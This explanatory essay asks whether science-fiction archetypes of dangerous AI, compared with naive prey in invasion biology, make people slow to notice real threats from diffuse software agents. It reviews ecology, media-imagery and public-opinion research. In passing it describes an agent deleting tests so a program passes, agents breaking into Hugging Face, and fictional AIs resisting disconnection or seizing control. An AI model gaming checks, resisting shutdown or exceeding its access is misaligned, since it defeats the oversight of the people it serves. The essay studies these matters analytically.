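# Science fiction and the misrecognition of AI threats

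## What is the archetype hypothesis and where does it come from?

The archetype hypothesis comes from invasion biology, the study of species that arrive in places where they did not evolve. According to the hypothesis, native prey recognise a new predator as dangerous only if it resembles a kind of predator they already know.

The same question applies to people and artificial intelligence. Both a robot soldier carrying a rifle down a street and a thousand software processes running on a company's servers may be AI systems doing harm. Nearly anyone would see the soldier as a threat. An employee looking at the servers might see nothing wrong, because the processes open files, send messages and log in with passwords, just as harmless software does. Films and novels about robot uprisings have given audiences decades of practice in recognizing threats like the soldier. Has that practice made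 them slower to notice the processes?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools and software to reach a goal, such as a coding assistant that reads a bug report, edits the program, runs the tests and tries again. The thousand processes are diffuse agents, meaning many software agents that act across ordinary computer systems and have no body or single centre. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 were of this kind. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. This does not require malice. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests may delete the tests.

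### Naive prey

Biologists call prey naive when they fail to recognise a new predator or respond to it effectively. *Naiveté and an aquatic–terrestrial dichotomy in the effects of introduced predators* (Cox and Lima, 2006) uses this idea to explain why introduced predators seem to do more damage in fresh water than on land. Animals have spread across the continents many times, so most land prey species have encountered most types of predator. Lakes and rivers are more isolated, and the fish species in a given lake may never have encountered a large predator that chases its food.

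The archetype hypothesis groups similar predators into archetypes. Cox and Lima defined an archetype as "the set of predators against which a given suite of antipredator adaptations is effective", which Carthey and Blumstein quote in their review, *Predicting Predator Recognition in a Changing World*. Under this definition, the prey's defences always work within the archetype, so no observation could refute the hypothesis. To test it, a biologist has to decide which predators count as similar before watching the prey. Carthey and Blumstein suggest taxonomic family as a practical stand-in for similarity, while others use body form and hunting behaviour.

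The best-known example is Lake Victoria in East Africa. Hundreds of species of small fish called cichlids evolved there without any large fish-eating predator. People introduced one, the Nile perch, in the 1950s, and about 40% of the native cichlid species disappeared within a few decades. The usual explanation is that the cichlids did not recognise the perch as a predator. But Sharpe, de Lira and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the prey naiveté hypothesis*, describe the cichlids' naivety only as "assumed", and newer evidence has weakened the explanation further. Ngoepe, Merz and colleagues (2024), in *Testing alternative hypotheses for the decline of cichlid fish in Lake Victoria*, recovered 635 fossil fish teeth from two cores of lake mud covering about 200 years. At the offshore site, the main group of cichlids had been declining since the early nineteenth century. At the nearshore site,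 the decline began around 1954, but perch became abundant there only in 1982–83. Ngoepe and colleagues think that nutrient pollution and fishing started the decline, and that the perch may have sped up the collapse.

Sharpe and colleagues ran a more direct test in Panama. The local prey, a small schooling fish, evolved with a predator that ambushes it at night. In the 1960s people introduced the peacock bass, a larger fish that chases its prey by day and so by most standards belongs to a different archetype. The researchers caught prey from a stream that the bass had never reached and from a river where it had lived for about half a century. They put the fish in aquaria in groups of three and added water carrying the scent of one predator or the other. Fish from the invaded river reacted to the scent of bass, but fish from the bass-free stream did not, which is consistent with prey that are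 naive at first and later learn or adapt. However, only one of the two populations reacted to the scent of the native predator, so a lack of reaction in this set-up does not always mean that the fish failed to recognise a danger.

Failing to recognise the predator is only the most basic way to be naive. The ecologists Peter Banks and Chris Dickman proposed three levels in 2007, which Sih, Bolnick and colleagues (2010), in *Predator–prey naïveté, antipredator behavior, and the ecology of predator invasions*, sum up:

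1. The prey do not recognise the predator as a threat.
2. The prey recognise it but respond in the wrong way.
3. The prey respond in the right way, and the response fails, for example because the predator is too fast.

Australian mammals may be at the second level with cats. *Australian native mammals recognise and respond to alien predators* (Banks, Carthey and Bytheway, 2018) analysed 94 responses to predator cues and found that the animals consistently recognised both foxes and feral cats. In four of the seven cat studies, however, the animals took more risks after detecting the cat. Some biologists count a further type of naivety, over-response, in which prey hide so much that they lose feeding time. *Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success* includes over-response alongside the three levels. Over-response is the closest thing in the animal literature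 to a false alarm.

### How well the biology holds up

The broadest evidence on naivety comes from *Global determinants of prey naiveté to exotic predators* (Anton, Geraldi and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled 40 studies from 47 sites. Prey were naive to introduced predators in fresh water and in the sea, but not on land. This agrees with Cox and Lima on fresh water and land but not on the sea, where they had expected prey to be mostly experienced. Naivety was strongest when the predator had no native relative in the same genus, roughly as the archetype hypothesis predicts. It also faded over time, and Anton and colleagues estimated that prey need around 200 generations to defend themselves reliably.

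A pooled analysis of this kind cannot easily tell whether prey are naive because they are isolated or because they have met few kinds of predator. Prey on islands and in lakes are isolated, so they have also met few kinds of predator. *Navigating new threats* (McKee, Hart and colleagues, 2025) examines a case where the two explanations make different predictions. Burmese pythons, brought to Florida through the pet trade, have spread through the Everglades since the 1980s. Florida is part of a continent, so if isolation causes naivety, the local mammals should be wary of pythons. If experience with similar predators is what matters, cotton rats, which native snakes regularly eat, should be warier than raccoons, which native snakes hardly ever eat.

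The researchers worked more than 300 km north of the invaded area, so that no animal in the experiment would have met a python. They mixed food into sand or wood pellets and measured how much an animal left when it gave up foraging. A frightened animal gives up sooner and leaves more. They placed a life-size replica of a python, a rattlesnake or a coyote half a metre from each feeding station, or a traffic cone as a new but harmless object. They compared each result with that from a night when nothing stood there.

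| | Cotton rats: change in millet left (out of 25 mL) | Raccoons: change in cat food left (out of 100 pieces) |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | −0.6 | −21.0 |
| Coyote | +4.4 | +13.9 |
| Python | +4.9 | −3.6 |
| Rattlesnake | +4.0 | −14.4 |

The cotton rats left significantly more food beside all three predators than beside the cone, and they were as wary of the python as of the rattlesnake, even though the python was new to them. The raccoons reacted clearly only to the coyote. These results fit the archetype hypothesis and count against the isolation hypothesis. They also fit the record in the Everglades, where raccoons appear much more vulnerable to pythons than cotton rats do.

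The raccoon result is weaker than that summary makes it sound. Raccoons left about 17 more pieces of food beside the python than beside the cone, half the size of the coyote effect. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), but the experiment had only 11 stations per treatment, so it cannot rule out that raccoons are somewhat wary of pythons. The study also compared only two species in one state park, so any other difference between rats and raccoons could be part of the explanation.

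The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Savviness of prey to introduced predators* (Wallach, Ramp and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 134 experiments in which small wild mammals smelled a medium-sized predator, such as a fox or a cat. The animals were equally wary of native and introduced predators, with a medium to large average effect of 0.6 standard deviations in both cases. Their wariness did not detectably depend on how closely the introduced predator resembled native ones, in ancestry or in traits such as diet and hunting style. It did depend on the size of the prey relative to the predator, which Wallach and colleagues interpret as a sign that animals track how dangerous a predator is to them.

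The two analyses mostly answer different questions, so this result contradicts Anton and colleagues less than it seems to. Anton and colleagues included both prey that had lived with the new predator and prey that had not. Wallach and colleagues included only wild populations that already lived alongside it, so every population in their data had survived first contact. They accept that animals are often naive at first, but suggest that the naivety can wear off quickly. One group of burrowing bettongs, small Australian marsupials, became warier within 18 months of exposure to cats. Wallach and colleagues' estimates of the effect of resemblance are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

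Other experiments cast doubt on the claim that prey recognise a new predator only if it resembles one they already know. *Antipredator Responses by Native Mosquitofish to Non-Native Cichlids* (Rehage, Dunlop and Loftus, 2009) compared mosquitofish from a part of the Everglades that a new predator, the African jewelfish, had invaded with mosquitofish from a part it had not reached. It found no difference in how the two groups responded to the jewelfish. The jewelfish may have resembled something the fish already knew, or the fish may have been wary of anything new or relied on general signs of danger. Carthey and Blumstein list several of these signs, including the sulphurous smell of digested meat and large forward-facing eyes. An animal that uses them can recognise a predator unlike any it has met.

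Sih and colleagues describe a tradeoff in how prey recognize predators. Prey that respond only to a specific cue, such as the scent of one predator, waste little effort but miss unfamiliar predators. Prey that respond to general cues, such as any large moving object, detect more unfamiliar predators but also flee from many harmless things. Which habit evolves depends on whether missing a predator or fleeing needlessly does more harm.

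The biology supports a modest version of the hypothesis. Prey are often naive at first contact, a new predator's resemblance to a known one probably helps them, and both general caution and experience can make up for a lack of resemblance. The evidence on first contact is more relevant to AI, because institutions have had very little experience with diffuse agents.

### From prey to institutions

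Animals inherit their cues for danger or learn them through experience. People do both, and they also take some cues from stories, including stories about things that do not yet exist.

The archetype hypothesis carries over to AI only if five claims are all true. Each leads to predictions and could turn out to be wrong.

1. Fiction supplies a dominant picture of dangerous AI. The picture, which one can call the fictional archetype, is of a machine that has a body, resembles a person, hates humans, acts alone and rebels openly. If the claim is right, people who describe a dangerous AI from memory should mostly agree on these features. It would count against the claim if bodiless or scattered AIs came to mind just as easily.

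2. The picture shapes what people believe about real AI. People who have seen more of this fiction should worry more about robots and, crucially, *less* about quiet software. Extra fear of robots would not be enough, because a viewer could come out of the cinema more worried about every kind of AI, and then the film would have made them more alert. Nor would a simple correlation settle the matter, since people who already fear machines may choose to watch films about them.

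3. These beliefs reach institutions. Laws, budgets and safety tests should then concentrate on machines with bodies or on open rebellion, and officials should reason from that picture when they explain their choices. The claim fails if the people who write rules get their ideas mainly from engineers, accident reports and lobbyists, whatever they watch at home.

4. Real AI threats lack the features of the picture. The record of incidents should consist mostly of software that has no body, bears no ill will and runs in many copies. A run of serious incidents with hostile robots, or with one machine that openly defied its operators, would undermine this claim, and the familiar picture would then be a useful warning.

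5. As a result, people miss or misclassify real threats. This claim predicts three sorts of mistake. People would miss misaligned agents by treating what they do as a bug or as routine traffic. They would raise false alarms over harmless systems that look or sound human. They would also choose wrong responses, such as searching for one machine to unplug while copies of the agent run elsewhere. If institutions spot threats that fit the picture no faster than threats that do not, the claim is wrong.

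The fifth claim is the easiest to believe on bad evidence. If a company fails to notice a swarm of agents in its network for a week, poor record-keeping, too few staff or the sheer volume of traffic could each explain the failure without science fiction. The fair comparison is with an equally quiet human hacker. If the company would have missed the hacker for a week too, science fiction doesn't explain the delay. If a security team spots the agents at once and responds sensibly, but the agents work too fast for it, that is a failure at the third level of naivety and not evidence that anyone had the wrong picture in mind.

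The problem with Cox and Lima's definition applies here too. After any missed incident, someone can say that the AI did not look like the ones in films, just as a biologist can say after an extinction that the predator belonged to a new archetype. The fictional archetype is therefore worth testing only if its features are fixed before anyone looks at the incidents.

Relying on narrow cues could also be worse for people than for prey. A cotton rat's fear of snakes comes from real snakes, so even a narrow cue is tied to a real danger, but a cue from a film may not be. Prey with narrow cues mostly overlook real dangers, whereas people relying on film cues could both overlook dangerous software and panic over a harmless humanoid robot.

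No well-known published study tests all five claims together, though an obscure one may exist. Such a study would need a design something like the one McKee and colleagues used. It would present the same signs of trouble, some matching the fictional picture and some not, to people with different histories of reading and viewing. It would also have to trace the effect from individuals to the decisions of the organisations they work for. Evidence on single claims is easier to gather, but it cannot show that the claims are linked, because the fifth could be true for reasons unrelated to the first three.

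## What do the machines of science fiction look like?

The archetypal dangerous AI in fiction is a lone, human-like robot in open revolt against people it hates. Researchers have counted some of these features in films, novels and comics. Films fit the archetype more closely than novels do, but neither fits it very closely, which suggests that fiction doesn't teach people a single picture of dangerous AI.

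### Counting fictional machines

*Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini et al., 2021) lists 108 different robots from 134 films, a few of them television series, that scored above 5 out of 10 on IMDb. It counts any artificial being that senses and acts by means of technology as a robot, so the list includes characters with no robot body, such as HAL, the spaceship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Samantha, the operating system in *Her*. Even so, 74 of the 108 had a humanoid shape, and 63 of those were visibly metal at some point in the film.

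The typical film robot has a human-like metal body and does not rebel. Of the 59 robots that worked as servants or assistants, 49 stayed loyal to their owners.

The humanoid share (69%) covers heroes and household helpers as well as villains, so it may not hold for villains alone. HAL kills most of its crew, and VIKI, the central computer in *I, Robot* (2004), tries to take over a city, yet neither has a humanoid body. Six of the 108 entries come from the Terminator films, which pushes the share up, as does the inclusion of Iron Man and Doctor Octopus, who are men wearing machinery. Nearly all the films were in English, most came from the United States or Western Europe, and fewer than 6% came out before 1980.

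Novels offer more variety. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto et al., 2022) examines 115 fictional AIs, 93 of which first appeared in novels. Six critics and a writer from Japan's association of science fiction writers helped choose them. Each AI was rated from 0 to 1 on qualities such as friendliness and human shape, and a clustering method then sorted the AIs into four groups.

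| Group | Number | Example | Human shape | Connected to a network | Acts as a crowd | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | Astro Boy | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Buddy (often a vehicle or tool) | 26 | HAL | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Skynet | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Machine (simple and inflexible) | 18 | Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.58 |

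Only 40% of these AIs were in the human group. Skynet, the military computer network that starts the war in *The Terminator*, belongs to the infrastructure group, which has no members from before 1970. That group was the largest in the works from 1996 to 2019, with 11 of 29, but the share is rough because the paper's text and table give different counts of works for each period.

The films probably had so many more humanoids for two reasons. A film has to put something on the screen, while a novelist can write at length about a machine that nobody sees. The Japanese experts also chose for variety and kept the original where several AIs were alike, so a random selection of science fiction would contain more copies of the familiar robot than this sample does.

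For diffuse agents, the crowd column matters more than the share of humanoids. Very few of the 115 AIs acted as a crowd. Even the infrastructure group, whose members nearly all run on networks, averaged only 0.16, so a networked AI in fiction is usually a single mind. Osawa and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to imagine an intelligence made of many simpler ones. This is a guess, since their data describe stories and not readers, but it fits the stories. There are exceptions, such as Greg Egan's story "Steve Fever", in which tiny machines form a group intelligence.

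Writers have also imagined dangers other than violence. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- People hope for much longer lives, and fear losing their identity along the way.
- They hope for a life free of work, and fear becoming redundant.
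- They hope that AI will fulfil their desires, and fear that people will stop needing one another.
- They hope that AI will give them power over others, and fear that it will turn against them.

Only one of the four fears, that AI will turn against people, matches the fictional archetype. The list does not show how common each fear is, however, so most films about AI could still be about an uprising.

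### Nine stories and five features

These surveys mix villains with helpers, so they cannot show how far the dangerous machines match the archetype. The table below scores ten machines from nine well-known works. *The Terminator* has two rows because Skynet and the cyborg that it sends to kill Sarah Connor are very different machines. The scoring rules are:

- **Body:** "yes" if the machine moves and acts as a physical thing, "partly" if the characters live inside machinery that it runs.
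- **Hostile:** "yes" if harming people is its aim, "partly" if it treats people as enemies to protect itself or gain power, "no" if any harm is a by-product of its task.
- **Human-like:** "yes" if it looks like a person, "partly" if it only sounds like one or does so only some of the time.
- **Single:** "yes" if the story has one such machine with one will.
- **Open revolt:** "yes" if it openly defies or attacks people, "partly" if it does so only late in the story or mostly in secret.

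| Machine | Body | Hostile | Human-like | Single | Open revolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Machine, *The Machine Stops* (1909) | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| The robots, *R.U.R.* (1920) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| HAL, *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Colossus, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The war computer, *WarGames* (1983) | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
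| The cyborg, *The Terminator* (1984) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skynet, *The Terminator* (1984) | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| The machines, *The Matrix* (1999) | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Samantha, *Her* (2013) | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| The Entity, *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023) | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |

The scores are judgements, and another viewer would change a few of them. The nine works are famous and were picked partly because they differ, so they can't show how common a feature is in fiction generally. Still, the archetype mostly doesn't describe even these classics. Only the Terminator cyborg has all five features, and it carries out the orders of Skynet, the machine that starts the war.

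Only three of the ten machines clearly have a body, and only two look like people throughout. Seven of the ten are a single machine with one will, which agrees with the low crowd scores that Osawa and colleagues found in a much larger sample.

Robots as people remember them can differ greatly from robots as they were written. In *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that introduced the word "robot", they are factory-made workers who rise up and wipe out humanity. They match four of the five features, but they are made of living tissue. Centauri Dreams' *Robot at 100* (2021) recounts that the playwright, Karel Čapek, insisted in a letter that they were biological. Metal robots came later and are now nearly universal in films.

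Film robots did not evolve steadily towards human form either. According to the Goethe-Institut's *Fantasies, power and humanity*, the AIs of 1960s and 1970s cinema were mostly supercomputers with distorted voices and blinking lights, and cyborgs took over in the 1980s. That oversimplifies the period, since Saffari and colleagues' list includes human-like robots in *Westworld* (1973) and *The Stepford Wives* (1975). But it does fit HAL and Colossus, and someone who learned about AI from films in 1970 might have been better prepared for an AI without a body than someone who did so in 1985.

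The Entity resembles the diffuse agents of 2026 more than the other nine machines do. It is a program that has entered intelligence networks around the world, fakes voices and images, and relies on a human henchman for physical work. A security team hunting for it would find altered data rather than a robot. But the film treats it as one character with one plan, and its enemies spend the story looking for the key that will let them control or destroy it.

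### Machines that follow their instructions

In several of these plots, the danger comes from a badly specified goal, which is much closer to misalignment than to hatred. In *Colossus*, the American government gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles to prevent war. Colossus links up with its Soviet counterpart, threatens to fire the missiles if anyone interferes, and announces that it will keep the peace by ruling the world.

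The military computer in *WarGames* has no ill will. A teenager breaks into it and starts what he thinks is a game about nuclear war. The computer keeps playing to win and does not distinguish the simulation from the real missiles, which it tries to launch. It stops only after running through every scenario and finding that none has a winner.

HAL, from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a harder case. In the film, it kills astronauts after learning that they plan to disconnect it, which Saffari and colleagues read as a desire to survive. But in Arthur C. Clarke's novel, HAL breaks down because it was designed to report information accurately and then ordered to hide the mission's purpose from the crew. Osawa and colleagues found the same pattern in other AIs of the buddy group, some of which run out of control because their human orders put them in a dilemma.

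Isaac Asimov wrote many stories about such dilemmas. His robots obey three laws, which forbid them to harm people, require them to obey orders and let them protect themselves, in that order of priority. The laws look complete, but as Osawa and colleagues point out, in most of the stories in *I, Robot* the robots' behaviour cannot be predicted from the laws alone.

In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, the main danger is a dependence that builds up through small conveniences, rather than a rebellion or a bad instruction. March-Russel's *When the Machine Stops* describes how Forster's characters live in underground cities, connected only by an electronic communications network. The Machine feeds them, entertains them and keeps them alive, and in time they come to worship it. Then it begins to break down. Nobody understands the whole of it anymore, so nobody can repair it, and its people die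 when it stops. In Cave and Dihal's scheme, the story belongs with the fear that people will stop needing one another. The Machine does attack people in one scene, when its repair apparatus drags a man back underground from the surface and kills a woman who came to help him, but almost nobody hears of it.

So a viewer who remembered these plots in detail would have some useful warnings. An agent that deletes a program's tests so that the program passes is doing, on a small scale, what Colossus does. The two films in the table best known for worrying American presidents, *WarGames* and *Dead Reckoning*, both have bodiless machines. If fiction makes people look for metal soldiers, the plots are probably not the main reason.

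### From the plot to the picture

Skynet is hard to draw, so the Terminator cyborg stands in for it, often as a metal skull with red eyes. HAL has no face, so people remember its red camera lens. In both cases, the part an artist can draw comes to represent the whole machine, and the image then circulates without the plot that explained it.

Campaigners have complained for years about the pictures that accompany writing on AI. Better Images of AI's *A Guide for Users and Creators* (2023) lists the usual clichés: a human-like robot, a glowing brain, the Terminator, Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam* with a robot hand, and too much blue. AI Myths' *AI equals shiny humanoid robots* collects examples of robots on articles that have nothing to do with robotics, including R2-D2 from *Star Wars* on a piece about small businesses. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, a writer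 admits to having used such pictures. These examples show that the habit exists, but people who look for clichés will find them, so measuring how common they are requires counting.

The strongest figures supporting the campaigners come from search engines. *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI on web search engines* (Makhortykh et al., 2021) found that on most engines, more than 90% of the pictures of AI showed it as human-like. On Google and Yandex, all of the first ten pictures did. The exception was Baidu, the largest Chinese search engine.

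Getty Images, which sells stock pictures, describes a different trend. *From Humanoid to Human* (Michalska, 2022) reports that humanoid robots were popular in 2016, but that data flows, holographic brains and circuit boards had replaced them by 2021. A later Getty article, Fredrickson's *Reimagining the Future of AI*, reports that 70% of popular AI pictures are futuristic scenes in dark blues and black. More than half of those without people show abstract points of light and lines. Neither article gives the number of pictures behind its percentages, and Getty has an interest in persuading customers that older pictures look dated. Still, Getty's account and the earlier one could both be right, because search engines may keep showing old pictures long after buyers have moved on.

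News pages are probably the best test, because a news picture is supposed to match its story. The most careful study, *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, 2025), recorded every object in 818 pictures from articles about AI in six German newspapers and magazines. The pictures date from 2019 and from the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

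| Share of all objects shown | 2019 | November 2022 to October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 44% | 45% |
| Robots | 16% | 7% |
| Computers and their parts | 9% | 13% |

Robots were a minority in both periods, and their share more than halved. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues suggest that journalists who had used ChatGPT began to think of AI as an ordinary computer program. Only 8% of the objects illustrating articles on generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, were robots. The robots that the papers did show were mostly human-like, 80% of them in 2019 and 97% in the later period.

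Other news studies found more robots. *The thousand faces of images in AI news* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used software to group pictures from AI news. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues report that robots were the most common type and became more common between 2015 and 2019, but note that the study does not name all its news outlets or fully explain how the software coded the pictures. They also cite a 2019 study by Kong, in which people appeared in 72% of the *New York Times*'s AI pictures and 85% of *China Daily*'s. Pictures of AI applications typically showed humanoid robots.

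The German result may not hold elsewhere. The sample was six serious national newspapers, and Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues left out the tabloids because those papers ran few illustrated articles about AI. They also recorded what each picture showed but not its style, so a friendly white android counts the same as a grinning metal skull. No well-known study has counted the skull, the red eye or the memes that use them. This gap is serious because a smiling android might lead people to trust AI too much, but would hardly lead them to expect a robot army.

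### The claim that survives

The first link of the hypothesis fails as originally stated, because fiction has no single picture of dangerous AI. Its classic villains include networks and a spaceship's computer, and several do harm by pursuing goals that people gave them. The pictures that circulate outside the stories are narrower. They show AI with a human-like body far more often than real AI has one, although this seems to be becoming less common in the serious press.

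Less obviously, the stories also give the danger a single mind. This is true of Colossus and the Entity as well as the cyborg, probably because a plot needs a character. The hypothesis should therefore be that pictures lead people to expect a body and stories lead them to expect a single villain with a plan. It predicts that people will be slow to see a threat in a thousand small programs with no face and no leader, and that remembering *Colossus* or *WarGames* correctly will only partly help.

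## Does fiction change what the public fears from AI?

Science fiction supplies the examples people use when they talk about dangerous AI, but researchers have found only small or uncertain effects on what people believe or support. The archetype hypothesis goes further and predicts that people who have absorbed the fictional picture worry less about threats from inconspicuous software. Only one survey gives this prediction any support.

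### How a story could change a belief

People who are absorbed in a story tend not to question its assumptions. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on this effect, including work by Melanie Green and Timothy Brock in which people who were more immersed in a story formed beliefs closer to it. Fiction influences people most when it is their main or only source on a subject, as it probably was for many people with AI before ChatGPT.

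A film can also affect someone who never believed it. In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI, arguing that people form opinions from whatever comes to mind most easily, usually what they have met often or recently. Most people can recall a robot attacking someone, if only from films, but few can recall a software agent changing files it should have left alone.

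Tversky and Kahneman also found that people judge whether something belongs to a category by how closely it resembles a typical member. This is the nearest human parallel to the archetype hypothesis. Someone who knows that films are invented may still tense up at a metal skeleton with red eyes and feel nothing about a program that copies itself to another server.

In a passage that the politics blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2018) quotes from their paper, the political scientists Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave reject the idea that audiences discard the fiction in a story and retain the facts. They think audiences build "synthetic experiences" out of stories, and that these affect how people understand politics and behave in it.

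These mechanisms should have different effects. If absorption matters most, keen viewers should hold different opinions from everyone else. If ease of recall matters most, the effect should reach even people who know the films only from jokes, and it should weaken as they gain real experience of AI. If resemblance matters most, general opinions about AI might not change at all, and the effect would appear only when someone had to decide whether a particular thing was dangerous. Most of the research measures general opinions, so it could miss an effect of resemblance.

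### Experiments with killer robots and film villains

An experiment is the most direct way to show that a story or picture changes opinion. Researchers randomly assign what each person sees, so the groups should not differ systematically in anything else.

In 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, an experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They asked people what they thought of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They also asked which of a list of popular films and series people had seen, several of them featuring killer robots. Half the sample got the film questions first, so the robots would be fresh in their minds when they answered the weapons questions. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed the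 answers.

The results were mixed. The label made no difference, and the reminder of films made no significant difference in the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more than others, and opposed them even more strongly if the film questions came first. This pattern appeared only among the keenest fans.

The gap between fans and other people is a correlation, and fans may differ in many ways besides their viewing. The extra opposition after a reminder is better evidence of a cause, because the researchers controlled the order of the questions. However, it comes from a small part of the sample, and effects found in only one subgroup often fail to replicate. The summary doesn't give the size of the effect.

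Carpenter had reported a similar result from an earlier survey about a campaign to ban the weapons. Support was the same whether the question called it the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots or a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. She concluded that the weapons frighten people whatever they are called.

Pictures of film villains do little by themselves. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, ran an experiment with 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some people then read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Others read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A further group read both statements, and the rest read neither. Each person also saw one of three sets of pictures, or none:

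- an Amazon smart speaker and the Siri logo
- two friendly-looking humanoid robots
- a Terminator with the Skynet logo, and Ultron, a robot villain from the Marvel films

The researchers then measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, by asking about developing it, funding it and banning it.

Support averaged 2.59 among people who read the hopeful text and 2.41 among those who read the threatening text. The difference was statistically significant but small (0.17 standard deviations). Neither group differed significantly from people who read neither text (2.50). The pictures had no detectable effect on their own (p = 0.25) and mattered only in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the speaker and Siri with the hopeful text, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw Skynet and Ultron with the threatening text.

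That half-point gap overstates the villains' effect, because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups of about 120 people each, and those two groups differed in both text and picture. Overall, the interaction between text and picture accounted for only about 1% of the variation in support. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people who know little about AI find a picture hard to interpret without a message to guide them. If so, a picture of the Terminator can strengthen a warning about AI but doesn't work as a warning alone.

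The null results of both experiments are hard to interpret because nearly every American adult had encountered the Terminator many times before taking part. Researchers can't assemble a comparison group that has never heard of it, so these experiments measure the effect of one more reminder, not of a lifetime of films. That reminder may do nothing because earlier ones have already had their effect.

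Neither experiment could have shown people becoming less worried about software. One asked about autonomous weapons, which are physical and kill people, so they already fit much of the fictional picture. Bingaman and colleagues asked about AI in general, so their single score combines attitudes toward robots and software.

### Surveys of viewers

Surveys can compare people with different viewing histories, which no experiment can create. But they show only a correlation between viewing and belief, which age, education or existing unease about machines may explain.

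Liang and Lee's 2017 US survey found that people who had seen more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. But it measured the two fears together, so its results can't separate fear of androids from fear of software.

In spring 2020, Nader and colleagues surveyed 1,222 people in the United States, with quotas for age, education and gender, and asked them to tick the things that AI can do. About half (624) ticked replacing human jobs, 532 ticked running surveillance on people, and 228 ticked taking over the world. People who named entertainment as a source of their information about AI were no more likely than others to tick taking over the world, but their odds of ticking job replacement and surveillance were each about 1.4 times as high. This is the opposite of what the archetype hypothesis predicts, since job loss and surveillance are the quiet dangers.

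The only result that fits the hypothesis comes from the same survey. Nader and colleagues asked people whether entertainment media show AI realistically, and compared those who said yes with those who said no. The percentages below come from their published counts, and the last row leaves out people with no view.

| Belief | Among people who find fictional AI realistic | Among people who do not |
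|---|---|---|
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| Optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |

People who found film AI realistic thought more about takeover and less about jobs and surveillance. The takeover difference may be due to chance. The paper reports a p-value of 0.005, but a standard chi-squared test on the four published counts gives about 0.19. The rest of the table describes people who are fond of AI and see less harm in it. They were also much more likely to say they could feel affection for an AI (42% against 15%, again excluding people with no view). Finding film AI realistic may just be part of liking AI.

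Brewer and colleagues used a US panel survey, which questioned the same people more than once between March and early October 2020. This design at least shows whether people's habits or their attitudes came first. People's use of technology news predicted how their support for AI changed. Their science fiction viewing predicted changes only in combination with the other habits the researchers measured, which were following technology news and talking about technology.

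Brewer and colleagues had suggested beforehand that news reports shape how people interpret fictional AIs, such as Skynet and the helpful android Data from *Star Trek*. In the coverage they examined from that period, 55% of the items presented AI as progress and 33% presented it as a danger. A viewer who also followed the news would therefore have seen more reasons to associate AI with Data than with Skynet. The order of events still doesn't prove causation, because a growing interest in technology could lead someone both to watch more science fiction and to change their mind about AI.

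A later survey, *Artists or art thieves* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2025), asked 1,035 Americans about image generators, a kind of AI that has no body. People who watched more science fiction were more likely to support AI art, and also more likely to believe that these programs would take jobs. This, too, is a correlation, because the study's experiment varied the tweets people read about AI art, not the fiction they had seen. Still, the finding about jobs is the opposite of what we would expect if science fiction dulled people to the harms of ordinary software.

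### What people picture

Scores for support or fear do not measure what people picture when they think of AI. When Nader and colleagues asked people to describe AI in one word, 37% chose a word such as "robot" or "android". Yet only 16% said they tended to think of AI as having a body, while 19% thought of it as bodiless and 51% said it depended on the context. From a list of images of AI, more people chose helpful robots (647) than killer robots (527).

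*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) found that about half of respondents gave a plausible definition of AI and a quarter associated it mainly with robots. A British survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal found a smaller share who thought first of robots. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so that share is probably lower now.

The fullest account of what people picture comes from Vicsek and Pinter's *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), based on interviews with 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest. None of them was studying a science or technology subject or working in IT, and 45 said they did not like science fiction. Half of the interviews took place between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and half between October 2024 and February 2025.

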